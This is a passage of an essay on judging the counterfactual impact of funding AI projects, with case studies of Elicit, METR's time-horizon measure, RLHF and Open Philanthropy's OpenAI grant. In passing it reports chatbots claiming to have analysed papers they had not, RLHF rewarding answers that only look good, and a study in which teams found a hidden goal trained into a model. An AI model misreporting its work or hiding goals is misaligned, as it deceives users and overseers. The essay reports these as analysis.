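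That last possibility matters more than the months. Suppose Timaeus does useful work for five years, and without Manifund there was an 80% chance that it would have started four months late and a 20% chance that the founders would have taken other jobs for good. The expected gain is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 60 = 15.2 months of work,

or about a quarter of the total. Only 3.2 of those months come from the earlier start. If the chance of losing the team was zero, the gain is four months, or 7%. To judge the grants, then, one should ask first what the founders' other options were.

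Howell's results make it plausible that a small first grant can lead to larger ones. They give less support to Hoogland's explanation that other funders could see who was backing the work. Howell found that officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so an award gave investors no real information about quality. She concluded that the grants probably helped because firms used the money to show that their technology worked. Santoleri et al. studied European grants and found that firms did no better after receiving a seal of quality without money. But a government seal is different from the support of researchers whose judgement other funders already trust. One of Manifund's four experts, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and knew his work at first hand.

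The four experts also share the credit among themselves. Suppose each gave $35,800 and the team needed $100,000 to start. Any three of them would have been enough, so each has a counterfactual value of zero, although together they may have brought the whole project forward. Each expert's Shapley value is a quarter of the total.

### Paying for results already achieved

If success is hard to predict, a funder might prefer retroactive funding, which means paying for results after they have proved valuable. For example, a foundation could promise $5 million to whoever creates an approval step that most writing tools adopt. If a team thinks it has a 1% chance of winning, the promise is worth $50,000 to it on average, which would just cover the cost of its project.

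The foundation no longer has to predict which projects will succeed, and it pays nothing for failures. But the team still needs $50,000 at the start, so it must find an investor who will provide the money in exchange for a share of the prize. The investor then has to make the prediction instead. That may be an improvement, because investors lose their own money if they choose carelessly. But it doesn't make hits any easier to recognise, and an investor with only 20 such projects would probably never be paid.

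A payment also cannot change what people have already done. It can influence only people who expected it, or what people do next. So when a funder rewards a result that its creators would have produced anyway, it pays for something it could have had for free. Suppose a prize fund pays $100,000 for each of ten results, and eight of them would have appeared without it. The fund has spent $1 million on two additional results, or $500,000 each. Even a crude test that excluded six of the eight, but also discouraged the creators of one of the other two, would lower that to $300,000, because the fund would pay for three results, one of them additional.

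Many people who have thought about such prizes still want to reward good work without asking whether the prize caused it. They argue that judges can assess a paper or a tool much better than they can assess what its creators would have done otherwise. If prizes depend on what creators would have done, every candidate has to seem likely to have given up without one, and those committed enough to work unpaid lose out to those who hid their commitment. Employers don't usually refuse to pay staff who would have worked for free. In the longer term, if people who do valuable work reliably end up with money, more of them can afford to enter the field and stay in it, even if no single prize changed what its winner did.

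The objection about incentives seems right for the details of a candidate's motives, which nobody can check. It is weaker for facts that judges can check. They can see whether a paper was already complete when the prize was announced, and excluding such papers requires no guess about anyone's character. (A funder who wants to support the authors' next project can still do so with an ordinary grant.)

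Judges can also see when several teams submit the same result. This matters because paying the full amount to the first to finish encourages teams to race. Hill and Stein mention theoretical work suggesting that such races waste effort on duplicate projects, and their own related research suggests that competing to publish first makes scientists hurry and do worse work. If two teams submitted equally good approval steps a few weeks apart, the foundation could give each its Shapley value, half the prize. If the foundation had announced this rule before they started, neither team would have much reason to rush out an unfinished version to beat the other.

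## Three AI projects examined for counterfactual effect

Three AI projects have succeeded visibly enough, and left enough of a record, for outsiders to attempt to judge their counterfactual effect. They are Elicit, a research assistant; a measure of AI ability devised by the evaluation group METR; and learning from human preferences, a way of training AI systems. For each project, a funder would want to know what people did and with what money, what followed, and who else was close to the same result. The funder would also want to estimate how much later the result would have come without the project, or what would have been permanently different, and to know how reliable that estimate is.

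The hit rate can't be calculated from these three cases, because they were chosen only because they succeeded. Three hits would be a rate of 10% if funders backed 30 projects of this kind but 0.1% if they backed 3,000, and the cases don't show how many were backed.

### Elicit

Elicit finds scientific papers that bear on a question, extracts data from them and summarises the results with references. Of the three projects, it is the closest to an augmentation tool funded as a bet. It came out of Ought, a non-profit that received $525,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2018, then another $1 million from Open Philanthropy and $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) records about $1.6 million more, and Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists $5 million in May 2022 for building Elicit. These grants total at least $8.2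 million, though much of the early money paid for research on how to split hard questions into easier ones.

In August 2022 Ought had ten people and little income from its product, Elicit. Ought's *AMA* mentions an experiment with asking for donations from researchers who used Elicit. Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding* reports that Elicit became a separate company a year later so that it could raise money from investors, and that Ought kept a stake. Investors put in $9 million in 2023, when Elicit reported over 200,000 researchers using it each month, and another $22 million in 2025, when it reported over 400,000.

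Elicit's present use is harder to measure. Its *AI for Scientific Research* says that over 5 million researchers trust the product, but the company was already using that figure in September 2025, and it reveals little about how many people use the product now. According to Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, about 30% of the twenty largest drug companies have signed agreements. The company's best new market is health economics, in which drug companies estimate how cost-effective their drugs are. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, co-founder Jungwon Byun says that academics and other individuals are still the largest group of users.

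Many other developers were close to offering what Elicit offers. UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, cites research that tested Elicit alongside SciSpace, ResearchRabbit, Scite, Consensus and several general chatbots. Google launched a "deep research" tool, which searches the web and writes a report with references, in December 2024, and OpenAI launched one in early February 2025. Elicit announced its own automated reports later that February, so Google and OpenAI can't have copied those. They could have copied Elicit's older literature searches, but there is no good evidence that they did, and finding and summarising sources is an obvious use for a language model.

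The publisher Elsevier also has a rival product, which opened in January 2026 with over 18 million articles and books, according to *LeapSpace goes live* (2026). An earlier announcement, *Redefining research*, credits Elsevier's own decade of experience with AI. A company would be unlikely to credit a competitor in a press release, so the announcement doesn't rule out Elicit's influence. But Elsevier had enough reason to build such a tool without Elicit's example, because it had so many articles to sell.

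If Elicit has made a lasting difference, it is probably by making the steps of a model's work visible. Ought wanted to supervise the steps of a model's reasoning instead of only its results, and expected this to be safer in the long run. In the current product, the model writes a short program that lists the steps, such as screening every paper and then extracting data from the ones that pass. Ordinary software runs the program, so the model can't skip half the papers and produce a report that says they were read.

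Andreas Stuhlmüller, the other founder, describes an informal test in the same interview. He and his colleagues asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed. By his account, the general chatbots apologised and admitted that they hadn't done the analysis. This is an anecdote, and Stuhlmüller has a product to sell, but many people who use chatbots for research will recognise the fault.

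Stuhlmüller thinks Anthropic has recently added a workflows feature with similar properties, though he hadn't followed it closely. He doesn't claim that Anthropic got the idea from Elicit. He says several companies noticed the same fault and are patching it, which sounds more like independent invention, as with Hall and Héroult, than imitation. Ought's approach has so far lost on the larger question of how to train models. Stuhlmüller says companies still train all the leading models on outcomes, which is why the fault exists.

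Ought probably gave researchers a usable assistant, Elicit, about a year early, though anything from a few months to three years is plausible. At 200,000 users a month, a year is 2.4 million months of use, for about $3.40 each in grants. That is good value even if many of those people would have found something nearly as useful. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that Elicit has permanently changed how other companies build such tools, but that figure is little better than a guess. AI research assistants would have arrived without Ought, but its grants seem hard to replace, at least before 2022, when it had little to sell.

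Elicit is also becoming less of an augmentation tool. Stuhlmüller recently had it redo some of the experiments from one of his old workshop papers, which took about ten minutes. The company is automating its own work too, and hopes to operate as if it had 10 or 100 times as many people. Barnett and colleagues would expect this of any augmentation tool that stays in business. Elicit's stated mission is better reasoning in high-stakes decisions, but the company concedes in its investor update that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI, and that much of the work consists of persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile. It plans to expand from there into policy and government. A donor who funded Elicit to bring about wiser decisions about AI has mostly not seen them yet.

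### METR's time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. In March 2025 it proposed to measure them by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer. In a simplified form,

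chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h),

where t is the time a person needs and h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A system with a horizon of four hours would complete 80% of one-hour tasks. (METR's own curve can be steeper or flatter than this.)

METR relies on donations, and the measure is only one part of its work, so the measure's cost is hard to isolate. Much of the expense comes from timing how long people take to complete tasks. If three experts each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, that task costs $12,000, excluding the cost of testing AI systems on it.

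The measure spread quickly. METR estimated time horizons for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it assessed them for OpenAI before their release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the GPT-5 assessment a big step forward in judging how much catastrophic risk a new model might pose. The UK AI Security Institute similarly rates hacking tasks by how long they would take an expert.

Forecasters have probably used it most. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the 2026 figures that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author thinks this suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

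It is harder to find a decision that the measure changed. OpenAI released both of the models that METR assessed. The assessments might have mattered if the results had been more alarming, but nobody can verify that from two releases that went ahead.

Others had most of what they needed to produce a trend like METR's. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, suggested ranking AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with estimates of how long each would take an engineer. Anyone could have drawn a trend from those estimates, and METR did so to check its own trend. Epoch AI has since built an index that combines many benchmarks and tracks progress without timing people, though its units mean little to a lay reader. Without METR, somebody would probably have published a similar trend within a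 year or so, using cruder data. It is less clear that anyone else would have paid for so many hours of skilled people's time.

By 2026 the measure was running short of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the group updates with new results, treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

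A simplified formula shows why the estimates become unreliable. If all 31 long tasks took a person exactly eight hours, the horizon that fits the results would be eight hours times the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

| Tasks completed out of 31 | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15 hours |
| 28 | 75 hours |
| 29 | 116 hours |
| 30 | 240 hours |

Going from 28 to 30 successes more than triples the estimate, and the two extra successes could easily come from luck or a badly written task. METR can fix this only with longer tasks, which cost more to time, and it already warns that it lacks the capacity to measure every new model. Very long tasks also involve a different kind of work, because people usually spend months on a project with colleagues, whereas METR gives an AI system a self-contained problem.

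This ceiling makes a lasting effect less certain, but it doesn't undo the effect METR has already had. For about a year, people who argued about the speed of AI progress had a number they could all understand. People may well keep describing AI ability in hours of human work after METR's own figures fall out of use. We can be fairly confident that METR brought the measure forward by months rather than decades, because so much of what it needed was public. How much good those months did depends on whether anyone with power over AI acted on the trend, and there is little public evidence that anyone did.

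### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a practical way to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write down. One of their examples was a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip. The system produced short clips of its movements, and a person picked the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the scores predicted the person's choices:

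chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that the person prefers A is 73%. The system then practised to raise its score, the person compared new clips, and the cycle repeated. Learning the backflip took about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

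Small teams at two leading laboratories did the work with the laboratories' budgets, so it was not strictly a niche steering project. But the people involved have argued about its replaceability in more detail than almost anyone else in AI.

OpenAI finished its first project applying RLHF to language models in 2019. Others there later used the method in products, including ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Training methods have since changed. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Companies also let AI systems do some of the judging, often against written principles. Since late 2024 they have put much more effort into training on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, which don't require anyone to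 choose between answers. Preferences still shape how a model talks to people, but they are no longer the main source of its new abilities.

Christiano assessed his own work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He was sure that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF and that companies would have adopted it once it was commercially valuable, though he didn't say when. He expected that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without his work. He also thought that training a model on good examples worked nearly as well at the time. In a footnote he guessed, "wildly", that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

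Christiano still thought the research had been worth doing, because it let people start on harder problems earlier. RLHF rewards answers that look good to a human judge, even when they aren't. He wanted to move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge, for example by debating each other. But he granted that most of this follow-up work had not gone well on models the size of GPT-3. It became interesting only with models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. The objection he found most compelling was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else meanwhile.

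Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He argued that if RLHF had been bound to happen, some other company should already have been doing it. The only one he knew of was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined. He didn't accept Schulman as an independent rival either, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully against it.

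Christiano replied that ChatGPT owed its success mainly to a convenient chat window, easy access and a public that hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. OpenAI had released one version of its model trained on highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took it as an example of what the next best method would produce. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as the Bing chatbot did.

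Their estimates came closer once they agreed on what they were measuring. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano then guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least four to eight weeks. That is roughly ten times Christiano's estimate of a few days, although Christiano was estimating only the effect of his own part.

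Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work had no effect, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that in most of science, the main effect of any work is that something happens sooner or in a different way, and that a harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. The commenter's argument is still useful as a warning against discounting only one side. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF as work that would otherwise not happen, while Christiano now played down its harms because others would have done it. If both the good and the harm came from having RLHF earlier, a replaceability discount applies to both.

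The best estimate of the delay depends on whether one means the method or the products. Academic researchers had been training simple agents from human preferences since at least 2011, but few people had a commercial reason to apply the idea to language models until those models were good enough to sell, around 2020. Without the 2017 work, RLHF for language models might have come two or three years later, while a product like ChatGPT might have been only a few months late. Christiano's account suggests that much of the head start on the method went into follow-up research that the models weren't yet good enough for. RLHF would very likely exist today in some form without its inventors. The length of the delay is much less certain, since two well-informed people who had argued about it for years still differed by a factor of ten.

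### Would AI look much the same?

All three projects have ties to the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, donors and campaigners who worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some sceptics think AI would have developed in much the same way without these projects. They note that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made dangerous machines a familiar idea, so politicians and religious leaders might have warned about AI anyway once chatbots became impressive. They also argue that companies have their own reasons to make models reliable and learn how they work, because customers don't want a product nobody understands.

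Defenders reply that the movement has trained many researchers, staffed government institutes and started groups such as METR, often by finding people who would accept lower pay. They also argue, as Christiano does, that doing things sooner matters.

The two sides often address different questions. Supporters point to a new institute as evidence that the movement has built something, whereas sceptics ask whether it has made the world safer or would have existed anyway. In one exercise at Anthropic, three out of four teams found a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The fourth, which could only question the model from outside, failed. This is progress for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, although one successful team searched the training data instead of using the field's main tools. But it doesn't show that companies wouldn't have paid for the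 same research anyway.

The three cases support the sceptics where the work had customers. People wanted research assistants and chatbots that follow instructions, and companies would have supplied them before long. The sceptics' argument is weaker for METR's work, since films don't show experts being timed on programming tasks and no customer was asking for it. Others think the movement changed a great deal but for the worse, partly through its role in the founding of OpenAI.

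A better test would compare companies that have many ties to the movement with companies that have few. If customer demand were enough to produce safety research, both kinds should do similar amounts of it. By one rough count of citations, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are ahead of OpenAI in interpretability and far ahead of everyone else, which fits the defenders' view better. But researchers who care about safety choose where to work, and some of those at Anthropic might otherwise have done the same research at another company or a university. The gap between companies therefore probably overstates what the movement added.

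## Harmful hits and displaced efforts

In most of the examples so far, a failed project was worth nothing and a successful one did good. But a project that changes the course of AI may change it for the worse, and a failed project may have displaced a better one. Hits-based funding answers the replaceability objection only if the gains from the hits outweigh these losses.

### The other heavy tail

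*Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that the usual reasons for expecting a few charitable projects to do enormous good are also reasons for expecting a few to do enormous harm. If so, a class of projects can do harm overall even though almost every project in it does good. Suppose 99 grants each add 10 units of value and one destroys 1,500. Together they lose 510 units, yet a funder who reviewed the first 50 would have an even chance of seeing only successes. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore reject the philosopher William MacAskill's claim that the value of a class of projects is roughly the value of its best member.

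People who believe that a few small projects do enormous good often point to extreme successes, but anyone can draw up a matching list of disasters. The Black Hand, a small Serbian secret society, helped plan the assassination that set off the First World War. Without the assassination, the war might not have happened or might have taken a different form. But such a list shows only that small groups can do vast harm, not how often they do. It is harder to think of a small group that created a harmful technology nobody else would have created.

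Systematic studies of how much good different projects do also provide evidence for the positive tail. The financial data on patents and start-ups provide no evidence about the negative tail, because an investor can't lose more than the money invested, a worthless patent costs its owner little, and the data don't record harm to other people.

The argument from inefficient markets is better. Investors compete for bargains, so bargains disappear quickly, but charity has no such mechanism, and outstanding opportunities can go unused for years. There is also little to force a harmful charity to close, since the people it harms don't fund it. A start-up with an augmentation tool does have paying customers, who would abandon a tool that harmed them but might keep using one that harmed other people.

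Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that a project's value is usually the product of many independent factors, which makes extreme results more likely. This argument applies to extreme harms only if at least one factor can be negative, which is plausible with AI. The effect of a new design depends on how many people it reaches, how much it changes what they do, and whether the change is good or bad. Reaching more people or changing their behavior more increases the benefit of a good design and the harm of a bad one.

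How much this matters depends on whether the harms are as large as the benefits. In the earlier power-law example, with a tail index of 1.1, the average project was worth 11 units. If a quarter of projects do harm, and harms and benefits have the same distribution of sizes, the average falls to

0.75 × 11 − 0.25 × 11 = 5.5.

The portfolio would still beat a safe grant worth 2 units as long as fewer than about 41% of projects did harm. But if the harms had a tail index of 1.05, the average harm would be 21 units, and the portfolio would average only 0.3 units per project if a third of projects did harm. A few dozen cases are too few to distinguish an index of 1.05 from one of 1.1, so nobody could tell from experience which portfolio they had.

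Finally, Kokotajlo and Oprea point out that before anyone has studied a project, its effect could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, and nothing justifies assuming it must be positive. But this range reflects how little the funder knows, not how common disasters are. For a simple writing assistant, a day of research might rule out most of the worst possibilities.

### When a failure takes a better project's place

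The argument most relevant to hits-based funding is about crowding out, in which a project prevents or weakens a better effort by taking its place, funding or attention. If a funder did not back a project whose success would be a hit, a more competent team might notice the need and take up the work. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that if the project deters that team and then fails, the loss is as large as the gain would have been from success.

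Suppose a project has a 2% chance of causing a success worth 1,000 units that would not otherwise have happened, and a 1% chance of preventing one that would. Its expected value is

0.02 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units,

not 20. A larger prize doesn't solve the problem, because it increases both terms. If the chance of displacing a success were 3%, a larger prize would make the project worse.

Suppose the chance of success is 5% with a project and 4% without it, a net gain of 1 percentage point. In 3% of cases somebody succeeds either way, in 2% success happens only with the project, and in 1% the project prevents a success. A funder who reviews past successes can ask how many would have happened anyway. That review misses the successes the project prevented, and the better team that would have achieved them may never have existed.

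The loss is as large as Kokotajlo and Oprea say only if the better team never returns. If publishers try a clumsy file format, dislike it and adopt a good one two years later, the clumsy format has delayed them by two years. It may even have helped by showing the next team what to avoid. Permanent displacement is more likely where only one project can win, as when publishers choose a format once and then build their systems around it.

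The Acton Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes a case outside technology. A local entrepreneur had a working solution to a village's contaminated water. Three later projects, which included free handouts and faulty filters, all failed, and each undermined her business. A funder who counted each failure as zero would have overestimated its value.

Funding can also crowd out other funding. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* explains that public money fully replaces private gifts only if donors are "pure altruists", who care how much a charity receives but not whether they are the ones giving. Most donors also enjoy giving or want others to see them give. Professional funders who compare results are probably closer to pure altruists, so they are more likely to withdraw when another funder contributes.

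A funder can also displace its own better grants. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* argues that impact depends largely on what the donor would otherwise have done. If a foundation funds a harmless tool that adds 5 units of value instead of one that would have added 8, the world is 3 units worse off than it would have been.

### OpenAI and the disputed grant

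OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, is the best-known AI project where people disagree about whether its success was good. Open Philanthropy already considered it one of the two leading laboratories of its kind in 2017, so it was not a niche steering project. But the foundation's grant to OpenAI that year was an explicit bet on influencing the direction of AI.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and another member were to oversee its work on safety and governance. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money, and said it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important. It also disclosed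 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Critics say OpenAI hastened a race among AI companies, both by advancing the technology and by drawing attention to it, and so left the world less time to prepare. Karnofsky himself has agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal. Defenders reply that all else was not equal, because OpenAI's researchers would otherwise have worked at companies such as Google or Meta, and that safety would have mattered less there.

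Some defenders add that Microsoft and Facebook might not have concentrated on language models at all if they had led the field. If so, OpenAI was harder to replace, but also more responsible for any race that followed. The dispute then depends on whether a few more researchers who cared about safety were worth more than extra time before the technology arrived. OpenAI might have sped up the technology by a year or less, while a company's culture could last for decades, or could disappear within a few years if caution puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle the question.

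In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky was virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. The commenter thought it would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner, or that its first donors would have given more. In the first case, the grant may have slightly delayed OpenAI's commercial turn.

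Another participant argued that research is unpredictable and that extra money buys extra attempts. In a simplified version of this argument, each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. If OpenAI could have paid for 100 experiments without the grant, another 30 would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. If it could have paid for 1,000, another 30 would hardly matter. A commenter who had served on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, thought the analogy was wrong because investors pay for a good story and smaller milestones.

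The grant may have had more effect as an endorsement than as money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the real benefit was Open Philanthropy's approval of it as an AI safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. If researchers or donors took the grant as a judgement about where safety work should happen, it could have crowded out other organisations, though Hoffman does not show that it did.

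Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI announced its new donors a little over two years after its founding. According to the commenter who had talked to him, he encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is hard to show what any board member changed. So it is uncertain whether the grant did good or harm, partly because its effect may have been small. The founding of OpenAI clearly had large effects, and it is uncertain whether they were good for a different reason. Open Philanthropy was right that the company would become extremely important, which is what a hits-based funder tries to predict, but predicting whether that would be good was much harder.

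### Discounting harm as well as good

If a project is replaceable, its funder deserves less blame for its harms as well as less credit for its benefits. Suppose a tool does 100 units of good and 60 of harm, and another team would have produced the same tool with 90% probability. The counterfactual value is

0.1 × (100 − 60) = 4 units.

Discounting only the good gives 10 − 60 = −50, while discounting only the harm gives 100 − 6 = +94. As in the dispute over learning from human preferences, people can reach almost any conclusion they like by discounting only one side. Discounting both equally shrinks the total without changing its sign.

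This holds only if the good and the harm are equally replaceable, and they may not be if a competitor copies only part of the project. Suppose a small team builds a writing assistant that learns an author's style and has an approval step. The approval step is worth $100 a year to each of 10,000 authors for three years, and nobody else would have offered it, so it adds $3 million. A large company then copies the style learning into an autonomous agent but leaves out the approval step. Because of this, a million authors each start losing $5 a year in fees one year earlier than they otherwise would have. The extra year costs them $5 million in total, so the project does $2 million more harm than good.

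The team can truthfully say that its approval step was irreplaceable and that somebody would have built the agent anyway. The calculation already includes both facts. If the company had been one month from adding style learning itself, the harm would have been only about $0.4 million and the project would have been worthwhile.

A funder should therefore estimate replaceability separately for each important effect. The best projects have benefits that nobody else would provide and harms that others would soon cause anyway. By this test, letting authors move their data to a competitor looks much better than improving how well a model imitates an author, because data portability gives the maker of an autonomous agent little to copy.

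### The most optimistic funder decides

Even funders who look carefully for harm can collectively fund too many harmful projects. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because estimates vary and only one member needs to be optimistic enough to act, the action happens too often, even if everyone wants what is best for all and nobody's judgement is biased. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

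It differs from the optimizer's curse, in which one funder compares many projects and picks one it has overrated. Here many funders judge one project, and the funder who most overrates it pays for it. If the true value is V, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x, the chance that at least one of N funders approves is

1 − F(−V)^N.

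A single funder approves a harmful project (V = −1) 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder approves it is about 50% with four funders and 82% with ten.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and Bostrom and colleagues use the case to show how one person's bad judgement can determine the outcome for everyone.

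Replaceability makes this worse. If one of the ten funders likes the harmful project but declines out of caution, there is still a 79% chance that another will pay for it. Each funder can reasonably think that refusing alone will achieve little, so the group needs a shared rule.

### What caution costs

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to apply it.

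The simplest approach is to share evidence and arguments before deciding. Funders can do this for most augmentation tools, but people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing may also be dangerous when the information itself is the risk.

Funders who can't communicate can each require a higher estimate before acting, much as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than an item seems to be worth. In one version of the model, where true values also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, four funders should each act only if their estimate is above 1 rather than 0. This cuts the chance that somebody approves a project with V = −1 from 50% to 9%, while a good project with V = 1 still gets funded 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, similarly objects to the idea that the curse afflicts all agents. But to set the right threshold,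 funders need to know roughly how many others could act, and they seldom do.

Finally, funders could keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines.

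Karnofsky expects the best projects to be ones that few people appreciate, so a vote can lead a hits-based funder to miss them. Suppose five funders judge projects independently, and each has a 30% chance of approving a hit and a 10% chance of approving a harmful project.

| Rule | Hits funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can act | 83% | 41% |
| A majority must approve | 16% | 1% |

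If hits and harmful projects are equally common, the vote does better only when the average harm is at least 1.7 times the average benefit. If each funder had a 70% chance of recognising a hit, the vote would fund 84% of hits and be well worth using. Voting therefore suits projects whose merits most competent people can see, and those projects are also the most likely to have other funders.

Giving every funder a veto would be a worse mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, since when anyone can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. In their model, five funders would all approve a good project with V = 1 only 42% of the time.

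*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that people already face too much pressure to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. One of its examples is Petrov, who would have reported the missiles if he had followed his orders. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear their principle would have improved history, though they suspect that people remember the lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong.

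A commenter on the post suggests a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which would let specialists develop unusual views but not act on them alone. Another notes that the curse assumes everyone is pursuing the common good. Venture capitalists mostly are not, so an agreement among philanthropists would do little to stop a harmful project that looked profitable.

Checking each grant for serious harms first costs much less than a vote. If a check adds $5,000 to each $50,000 grant, a funder with $1 million can make 18 grants instead of 20. At a hit rate of 1%, its chance of backing at least one hit falls from 18% to 17%. Kokotajlo and Oprea add that this research may reveal ways to stop a disaster someone else would cause, which could be as valuable as a hit.

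The check could also sort projects by how reversible they are. One enthusiastic funder should usually be free to back a writing assistant, because the team can withdraw it if it turns out to harm authors. Funders should discuss a project such as a method for imitating an author's style with others before paying for it, even if they lose some hits, because nobody can withdraw the method once it is published.
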